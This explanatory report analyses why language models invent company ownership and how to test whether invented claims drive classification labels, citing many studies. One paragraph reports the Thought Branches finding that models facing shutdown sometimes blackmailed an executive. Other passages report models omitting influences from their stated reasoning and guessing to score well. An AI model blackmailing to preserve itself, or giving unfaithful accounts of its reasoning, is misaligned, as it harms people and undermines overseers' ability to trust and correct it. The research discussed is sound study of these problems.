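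### Influence from the rest of the prompt

Prompts also contain instructions, examples and sometimes records of other companies. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests how irrelevant text affects factual answers. Llama 3, for example, gave English as the original language of a work called *A Hunting Accident*, but answered Japanese when the question followed an unrelated sentence about a Toyota car.

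The researchers paired 27,600 factual queries from 39 relations with up to 3,900 unrelated sentences each, for 106 million combinations. The added sentence changed 38.3% of answers from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 48.0% from a Mistral model. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

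Cheng and colleagues argue that the model first selects the type of answer, such as a language, and then combines it with a feature from the context, such as Japan. They checked 500 answers that became likely only after the irrelevant sentence was added. Of these, 84.4% were of the right type, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the added sentence, and 71.0% did both.

The models' internal computations were consistent with this account. General words such as "languages" scored highest in Llama's earlier layers, but specific candidates overtook them in later ones. Information from the question and from the added sentence took separate routes and competed to determine the answer. When the researchers blocked information from the added sentence at two layers, 465 of 1,000 answers that the sentence had determined switched back to candidates that fitted the question alone. Irrelevant text had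 about the same influence on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

In one example, Pythia 12B had to complete a sentence about where a programme called *Valiant Lady* premiered. When an irrelevant sentence about a man who worked in Ottawa came first, the model answered CBC, the Canadian broadcaster. Without that sentence, its answer began with "September".

A similar process could produce Oberhaus. The question about independence introduces the idea of a corporate group, and other text in the prompt could supply details about that group. If the department had sent Tarnwick's record in a batch with those of German valve makers, the model might have combined "industrial group" with "German" and produced a German-sounding owner. The department could test this by resending the record alone several times to see whether Oberhaus still appears. Cheng and colleagues studied base models without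 chat training and did not test company classification.

### Not knowing, and failing to use what the model knows

The explanation so far assumes that the model has learned nothing about Tarnwick's owner, but a model can also give a false answer when the right one can be recovered from its internal vectors. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "the capital of England is Oslo", and had it complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, the true answer was the model's first choice only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the linear map for the relation to the model's vectors, the true answer came first 54% of the time.

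In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated the two situations by asking three models with seven to nine billion parameters each trivia question six times. A model counted as knowing a fact if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between. On TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, the models knew roughly 66% of the answers and did not know roughly 30%.

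The researchers then asked the models the known questions again with different prompts, some of them harmless. The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

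To check that the two groups differ, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' vectors towards those that accompany correct answers. This should help only if the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, the shift corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction, but most errors of both kinds remained. Either the models had some of the supposedly unknown facts, or the shift produced a few right answers by luck.

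The Tarnwick error probably occurs because the firm is so obscure that the model never learned about its ownership. Errors about Blue Aerospace, the HEICO subsidiary, could have a different cause. A model that has learned who owns Blue Aerospace might still name the right parent under one prompt and the wrong one under another. Better prompt wording could reduce errors of this second kind, but it can't retrieve a fact about Tarnwick that the model never learned.

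The purchasing department can't run the six-answer test on Tarnwick because the test requires knowing the right answer in advance. The department could run the test on suppliers whose owners it has already confirmed, then put the same suppliers through its normal classification prompt. Comparing the results would show how often the prompt leads the model to name a wrong owner when it can name the right one.

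## Why the model answers when the record is insufficient

A model with no information about Tarnwick's owner could still have answered INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates hallucinations that come from the prompt from those that come from the model, and failures to abstain can be divided similarly. Training may have rewarded the model for answering when it should abstain, or the prompt may include no label for abstaining, as is the case with many real prompts. The Tarnwick prompt included one, so training is the more likely cause there.

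### Errors that begin in pretraining

The best-known account of training's role in hallucination is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers behind the preprint worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its training text. False statements in that text can cause hallucinations, but the researchers prove that a pretrained model can be expected to make errors even if the text contains none.

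The proof connects two tasks, producing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid, and E the set of plausible statements that are wrong. A test of the second task mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors from E. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is

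err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, as they do for statements about who owns a company. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. If both terms are negligible and a model misclassifies 10% of the test items, at least 20% of what it produces will be wrong.

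The factor of two follows from how the model distributes probability. The model is relatively likely to produce a false statement above the cut-off, and it gives too little probability to a valid statement below it. Since the model's totals roughly match those of the training data, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the cut-off, most of which are false.

How many items a model misclassifies depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Birthdays don't. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

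err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound needs a lot of data to be informative, because with a million examples the third term still subtracts about 12 percentage points.

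Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. The idea comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is also about a fifth.

Tarnwick's ownership may appear once in the training data, perhaps in a local newspaper, or not at all. The theorem fits this case only loosely, because it assumes that all answers are equally likely, whereas engineering groups tend to buy engineering firms. It also applies only to pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

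### Scoring that rewards guesses

Later training reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

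The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine of them scored this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could get a lower grade than a reply with factual errors.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, they added to the prompt that only right answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

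| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than the other model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini.

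*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the incentive is even stronger when a model picks from a list. A random choice among three labels is right a third of the time.

### When abstaining pays

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. Let t be a confidence target between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

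p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points on average. At 90% the average is zero, and at 80% it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00.

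Suppose a model can use only the general pattern in the GLEIF data to classify Tarnwick, where 89% of entities reported no parent and 8% reported one. With a penalty of 9, INDEPENDENT would score 0.89 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10, just below zero, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.75 and a penalty of 3, it would score 0.56, so the model should answer INDEPENDENT. SUBSIDIARY would lose points at either target. The right target for a working classifier depends on how much harm its errors do.

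A reward for guessing can explain why the model answered, but not why it answered SUBSIDIARY, since the best guess was INDEPENDENT. Something must have raised the probability of SUBSIDIARY, presumably the invented acquisition. A confidence target offers little protection when the model wrongly gives an answer a high probability.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers helps somewhat. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated rewards for abstaining equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more often as the reward rose. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points when the prompt stated the rule and 0.05 when it did not. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

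The experiment also showed how scoring models by accuracy can discourage a useful remedy. When each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, it made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that this account assumes the model can represent facts and detect when one is missing. The paper argues that incentives can change a model's behavior but can't connect the model to the world.

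GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of SimpleQA questions without an instruction to guess, and got about 43% of those right. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong, which suggests it had some internal signal of whether its answer would be right. The signal was weak, though, since more than half of the answers it gave without the instruction were wrong.

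Another criticism, from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate them in an experiment. The 2026 paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with unanswerable ones. The model can retrieve little in either case, but the two kinds of question call for different honest answers.

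There is more direct evidence that rewards in training can change how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model's answers earn points. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This does not show that public leaderboards taught commercial models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for leaderboard scores when they choose data and methods, but did not test this. In its summary of their preprint, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

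The theory also uses a narrow definition of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2024 framework behind this work defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a real acquisition that no such document would mention counts as a hallucination. The newer proof allows any set of plausible errors, but it still assumes error-free training text, and company data contains errors.

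*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, that fundamental limits and imperfect data make some hallucinations inevitable and that scoring adds to them. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. A classifier can abstain only if its output format allows it.

### Formats that rule out abstention

If the purchasing department had offered only two labels, INDEPENDENT and SUBSIDIARY, constrained decoding would force the model to output one of them, even if their probabilities were almost equal. Training the model to be more honest would not help, because it still could not write anything else.

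Kalai and colleagues have a theorem for this situation too. If every question has exactly one right option out of C, and the model can't abstain, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt,

where opt is the lowest error rate that this type of model could achieve when judging whether an option is valid. With two labels, the factor in front of opt is 1. Suppose one company in ten has a parent and the records contain no clue as to which. The best available rule is to accept INDEPENDENT every time, which is wrong for 10% of companies, so the model must mislabel at least 10%.

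A required field can create a similar problem in the explanation. If the schema requires a parent company's name and doesn't permit an empty value, the model has to write something there. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of software that extracts data from medical studies, covers several studies that reported a related error, in which missing information led models to invent plausible content. In one case, models made up the number of participants. Models fine-tuned on randomised trials also supplied details typical of such trials when the text described a different kind of study.

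A correctly completed form is weak evidence that its contents are right. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) examined one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on tasks with strict output formats. Prompts that resembled a test made the model follow the format more closely, for instance by listing exactly three items. They did not improve the content. For example, the references it gave were no more likely to have working identifiers.

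### The prompts in MONETA

In the MONETA benchmark, a line or two of the prompt determines whether the model is told it can decline to answer. The main prompts tell the model to rely solely on the business's name if it receives no other material. Yüksel and colleagues then add one of two sets of output instructions. The plain-text version asks for a section code, or UNK if the model is not sure. The JSON (a structured text format) version asks for a short explanation followed by a code and doesn't mention UNK.

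For extra tests on two text-only datasets, the researchers used a stricter prompt that made abstaining a mistake: "If unsure, pick the single best letter".

In one version of the system, separate agents first search each source for clues about the business. They must not guess, and must report when they find nothing. But the prompt for the final decision requires the model to use the business's name alone if there are no clues. The model can therefore still assign an industry label after an agent reports that a website contains no evidence.

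Even where the prompt allows UNK, answering UNK can't improve a model's accuracy, because all 1,000 businesses have a known section. Yüksel and colleagues therefore also report the share of UNK answers. They concluded from this share for the InternVL 3 family of open models that a business's name alone is not enough for a robust prediction. Adding text about the business reduced the share more than adding images did.

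The accuracy of a small model, InternVL 2.5 4B, rose from 6.4% to 23.1% when the output format changed from plain text to JSON. The study attributes this gain to asking for an explanation, but the change in format also removed the mention of UNK, so part of the gain may come from guesses that replaced abstentions. The accuracy of the three commercial models changed by less than one percentage point.

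In a benchmark, it is reasonable to tell a model to choose a section even when the record is insufficient. The researchers know the right section for every business, so they can count the wrong guesses, and nobody acts on those guesses. If every model has to answer, a cautious one doesn't lose points for declining. Giving the model only the name is also a sensible way to measure how much a name reveals.

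The purchasing department, by contrast, has no list of right answers. It would receive a label for every supplier and could not tell which ones were guesses. The guesses would probably also be worse, because a company's name is a better clue to what it does than to who owns it.

### How often current models guess

The best recent figures come from tests of factual recall. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests models on difficult questions in six domains, including business and law. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, which also include partial answers and refusals.

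Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 69%.

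The table applies the scoring rule above to two of these models. The percentages for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate. All figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −130 |

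Fable is ahead if errors carry no penalty and far behind if each one loses 9 points. It might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated such a penalty, so the last column shows the score for its usual behaviour rather than the best score it could get.

Leading models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which implies that when it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the progress since then is probably larger than the scores suggest.

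A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. In another set of results from 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### From factual questions to company labels

The questions in AA-Omniscience have documented answers, and a model earns a point for recalling one. The benchmark can show whether a model declines to answer when its memory fails, but not whether it recognises that a record is too sparse. A classifier that may use only the record should abstain even when it remembers the owner. AA-Omniscience did not test company classification, and its rates do not estimate how often a classifier invents an owner.

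A guess of INDEPENDENT would also be right for most entities in the GLEIF data, while a guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. A model could therefore have good grounds for a label but none for naming an owner. A test with open questions would catch the invented name but reveal little about the label.

The Tarnwick prompt makes abstaining easier by listing INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE as an possible answer. Whether a developer's tests reward that choice depends on the answer key. If the key comes from an ownership registry, the right answer is always INDEPENDENT or SUBSIDIARY, and every abstention counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues mention the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which "I don't know" is the right answer to many questions. If the key for a company classifier listed INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE for records like Tarnwick's, even simple right-or-wrong scoring would favour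 a model that abstained on them.

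## Inventions that change the label and inventions that do not

Only an experiment can show whether a real classifier's label depends on a false owner, as it does in the Tarnwick example. Researchers have run similar experiments on exam questions, job applications, investment rankings and other tasks, but none of the studies below tested invented acquisitions. These studies show how to run such an experiment and how its results can mislead, but not how often the Tarnwick error occurs.

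### The label without the claim

A claim is output-altering if the classifier would have given a different label without it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different labels, and the comparison has to be between probabilities:

effect = P(SUBSIDIARY | record, claim) − P(SUBSIDIARY | record, no claim).

Suppose the purchasing department runs the model 100 times from the end of the sentence about Oberhaus, and 92 runs end in SUBSIDIARY. It then restarts the model from just before that sentence until it has 100 runs without a named owner, and 31 of those end in SUBSIDIARY. The effect is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, so the claim strongly influences the label. If the same procedure gives 92 and 91 for the founding year, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

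Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this procedure to find the sentences that matter in a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. They compared the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

importance = D_KL[p(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence kept)].

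Only runs in which the replacement has a different meaning count. If all the other Tarnwick runs end in INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE, the importance of the acquisition is

0.31 × ln(0.31/0.92) + 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.08) ≈ 1.15,

compared with about 0.0007 for the founding year. The divergence has no direction, so the simple difference is more useful to someone who wants to know which label the claim favoured.

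To test the label with "no claim", the department should remove all unsupported statements about ownership together. If the model writes "Brennfeld Holding" in place of Oberhaus, the label will probably stay the same, but only because one invention has replaced another. An explanation can also contain two false claims that would each be enough to produce the label, such as an acquisition and a statement that Tarnwick is a division of a larger firm. Removing either one alone would leave the label unchanged, so both would look harmless. When all the statements are removed together, the result applies to the whole group and not to any single statement.

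### Stated reasons and actual causes

Reading the explanation would take much less work, but an explanation can fit the label perfectly without having helped produce it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two definitions of faithful reasoning. The weaker one requires only that the model's steps match the correct chain, while the stricter one requires that changing a step changes what follows. A model that settles on its answer early and then writes matching steps can meet the weaker definition but fail the stricter one.

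In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that some of the reasons models stated had little effect on their decisions. In their test scenario, an AI assistant that is about to be shut down discovers compromising information about an executive. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences about their own survival. Keeping such sentences out of the reasoning hardly changed the decisions, while sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

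Another of their tests is closer to company classification. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided, yes or no, whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Runs containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A reviewer looking for sentences that often accompany a label would have ranked this one near the top.

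In the same test, the researchers changed only the candidate's name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models virtually never mention such influences in their reasoning, but the names changed which ordinary-looking reasons the model gave, such as that the candidate was overqualified. Across eight prompts, differences in these reasons statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

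Similarly, if Tarnwick's name resembles those of subsidiaries in the training data, that could make the model more likely to write that someone acquired the company. The invented acquisition would then change the label, but the explanation would not reveal that the name led the model to invent it.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers usually study unmentioned influences by adding a hint to a question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased features of a prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning (recounted in Young, 2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the work to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hints that had influenced them, and that for some types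 of hint their reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time.

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's thinking and the answer shown to the user separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
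| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A purchasing department that stores only the short reason in the output would miss much of what a reasoning model wrote. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These percentages are rough because they come from searching for a list of words. Words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear without referring to the hint, and a paraphrase can mention the hint without using any of the listed words.

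How information reaches the model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a preferred answer. All 15 were more likely to follow a cue without saying so when it appeared in a tool's output. The finding may also apply to company classifiers, which often get their records from a database tool, although the study did not use company records.

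Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer the model had not given before, then let it continue. An output counted as faithful only if the model changed its reasoning or answer in response, and each stage of the output agreed with the stage before or explained the change. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed this test.

In most of the failures, a model argued for one answer and then gave another, so that figure does not mean that half of all stated reasons have no effect on the answer. A company classifier with this fault might write that nothing in the record suggests a parent company, then output SUBSIDIARY. A reader could catch that contradiction, but not a false reason that agrees with a false label.

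### Deleting the claim

The most direct test is to delete the sentence about Oberhaus and let the model continue from there. Deletion is better than negation because "Tarnwick has not been acquired" is as unsupported as the original claim and would push the model towards INDEPENDENT. If the explanation needs a replacement sentence, "The record names no parent" is at least true.

The model may write the deleted idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues handled this by deleting the idea until it stopped reappearing and counting the attempts. Sentences about survival usually disappeared after one to four attempts, while important planning sentences were harder to remove. If the department deletes the Oberhaus claim once and the model writes it again, the claim will wrongly appear to have had no effect.

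Stopping the model immediately and demanding a label would prevent this but cause a different error. Bogdan and colleagues point out that a model may reliably write a necessary step late in its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short removes that step, so the test cannot show how much the earlier sentences contributed.

Inserted text can also affect a model differently from text the model would have written. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome, and the models often ignored them or quickly moved on. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

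Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found an error in the opposite direction. They conclude that editing text overstates how far a model's answer depends on its stated steps. Their models followed chains of made-up facts, writing down the result of each step. When the researchers replaced a result in the text, Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and swapped the model's internal vectors for that step with vectors from a run in which the step had a different result. This changed the answer in 76.9% of cases.

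The swap may explain part of the gap. Even when the researchers swapped the vectors for the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed, the answer changed only 83% of the time. The text edit is also closer to the purchasing department's practical question of whether the label would change without the sentence. The two studies used very different tasks, but together they suggest that an edit can fail because the model ignores it, or exaggerate the sentence's effect because the model rereads the altered text. Having the model generate its own replacement, as Bogdan and colleagues did, makes it less likely to ignore the edit.

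Han and colleagues note that providers of closed models often protect the reasoning against such edits, for instance by checking a signature. When Han and colleagues supplied the altered reasoning in a separate message, models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

### Asking for the label first

The department could instead have the model give the label before the explanation, so that the sentence about Oberhaus cannot influence the label. If Tarnwick's label then changes from SUBSIDIARY to INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE, the written explanation is a plausible cause of the original label.

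But the order in which a model gives its label and evidence can affect the label for other reasons. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked models to label texts and support their labels with evidence, in either order. GPT-4's accuracy differed significantly between the two orders on three of five datasets, and it was mostly better when the label came first. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference.

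Extra text can also help a model regardless of what it contains. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model apparently used the additional tokens for further computation. A model that gives its label first can use neither that computation nor the false claim when choosing the label. Testing a version with filler text before the label would help separate the two effects.

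The reversed format also helps little with reasoning models, because they can generate reasoning about Oberhaus before filling in the label field.

### Hiding the company's name

Replacing "Tarnwick Controls Ltd" with "Company_042" can also reveal associations that the model never writes down. Cuccarese (2026) developed this method in *Epistemic Blinding* to measure how much a model's output depends on what it remembers about a name. In one test, Claude was instructed to rank about 500 large American companies as investments strictly by normalised financial data. When codes replaced the stock tickers in the prompt, an average of seven of the top 20 companies changed.

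The study compared blinded prompts only with unblinded ones, so some of the seven changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because some companies consistently moved in the same direction. For example, the health insurers ELV and CI rose in four of five runs when their tickers were visible.

Even when a code replaces a company's name, other fields can reveal which company it is. Tarnwick's web domain would probably have to be removed too, and perhaps a description of an unusual product. The code also removes any legitimate evidence in the name, such as the German word for a gravel works in the MONETA data.

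Masking can change how a model interprets the remaining text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had models predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. All the calls in their main test took place after the model's training data ended, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. The model still predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from the masked ones. By one of their estimates, 40.6% of the loss occurred because the model used different evidence, and 59.4% because it interpreted the same passages differently. For instance, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs can be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company.

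*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that masking lowered performance on most tasks but improved most models' results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which it suggests is because the models hallucinated less. So if Tarnwick's label changes when a code name replaces its name, the name or something the model associated with it probably mattered. The change does not show whether the cause was the invented acquisition, the sound of the name or an accurate memory.

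### Supplying the true owner

The department can also add a verified statement to the prompt, such as "Tarnwick's founders own all its shares", and see whether the model answers INDEPENDENT. If it does, the model can use ownership information when the prompt includes it. That doesn't prove that the invention caused the original label, because a good classifier would respond to the new fact even if it had first chosen SUBSIDIARY based on the company's name.

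A label that stays wrong is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. The model may have failed to use the statement, or it may have identified the conflict and then returned to its earlier assumption. *PHRBench* (2026) describes this second pattern in science questions with false premises added. One added premise was that electronegativity, an atom's pull on shared electrons, always increases down a group of the periodic table, but it decreases in the trend the question asked about. Models often recalled the correct rule in both successful and failed attempts. In the failed attempts, they identified the conflict but later went back to treating the false premise as binding.

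A company classifier could make the same mistake if it invented a false owner itself. The department should therefore check both the label and whether the explanation mentions the correct owner.

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

All these tests compare two runs, which can differ even if nothing has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that task. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on clearer cases should vary less.

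Classification results are equally mixed. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models sorted software tests by whether they give unreliable results. Between 0% and 25% of labels changed when the classification was repeated, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. For two of the three models, labels varied most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples.

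Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels more than rerunning the same prompt. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model to judge research questions at temperature zero. Two identical runs agreed on 93% to 97% of labels. When the researchers replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, agreement fell sharply, and the model left one code unused. The department should keep its label names and instructions the same throughout.

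A plain re-run does not show how many labels change simply because the text was edited. To measure this, the department could delete an irrelevant sentence, such as the one with the founding year, and count how many labels change. In a similar control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted the swapped vectors at a random place in the text, and the answer still changed to the predicted one in about 11% of cases.

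### A worked count

Suppose the department classifies 1,000 sparse records, and 120 explanations assert a corporate link that the record does not support. Removing the link changes 30 of those 120 labels. Running the same 120 prompts again without any edit changes 6. The estimated effect of the links is

30 − 6 = 24 labels,

which is 24/120 = 20% of the explanations with an unsupported link and 24/1,000 = 2.4% of all records.

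Counting every unsupported link would put the problem at 12% of records, and skipping the re-run would put it at 3%. The third figure, 2.4%, is an estimate for the whole set and does not identify which 24 of the 30 labels changed because of the link. To identify them, the department would have to repeat both versions of each case many times. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repetitions on average for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

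The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small. If none of the labels that changed in the re-run were among the 30, an approximate 95% interval for the 24 is 13 to 35. The estimate also covers only links that the model wrote down. A false association may have changed some labels among the other 880 records without appearing in the explanation.

### Changes for better and for worse

A link can change a wrong label to the right one. The link may be a real acquisition that the model learned about in training but the record does not mention. It may also give the wrong owner for a company that really is a subsidiary. If a model linked Blue Aerospace to a group other than its owner, HEICO, the label SUBSIDIARY would still be correct.

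Someone has to look up who actually owns the companies to tell these cases apart. The table continues the constructed example. "True" and "false" show whether a definite label matches the facts.

| Change when the link is removed | After removal | Plain re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label becomes an abstention | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| False label becomes a true one | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| True label becomes an abstention | 7 | 2 | 5 |
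| True label becomes a false one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 24 |

If the department allows the model to use its memory, the links made 18 labels worse and 6 better. That leaves a net 12 labels worse, which is 1.2% of all records and half the number of labels that changed.

If the model must instead use only the record, the right label for all 120 sparse records is INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE. Removing the links then corrects 20 labels and replaces four unjustified labels with other unjustified ones. The model's behaviour is identical under both rules, so a report on such a test should say which rule it used.

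The same distinction matters when reading studies that hide names from the model. In Cuccarese's main application, which ranked genes as possible drug targets, hiding the gene names changed 16% of the top 20. Both lists included the same number of targets that already had approved drugs. The names influenced the model, but the study could not show which of the new candidates were better.

### Whether false intermediate facts make answers worse

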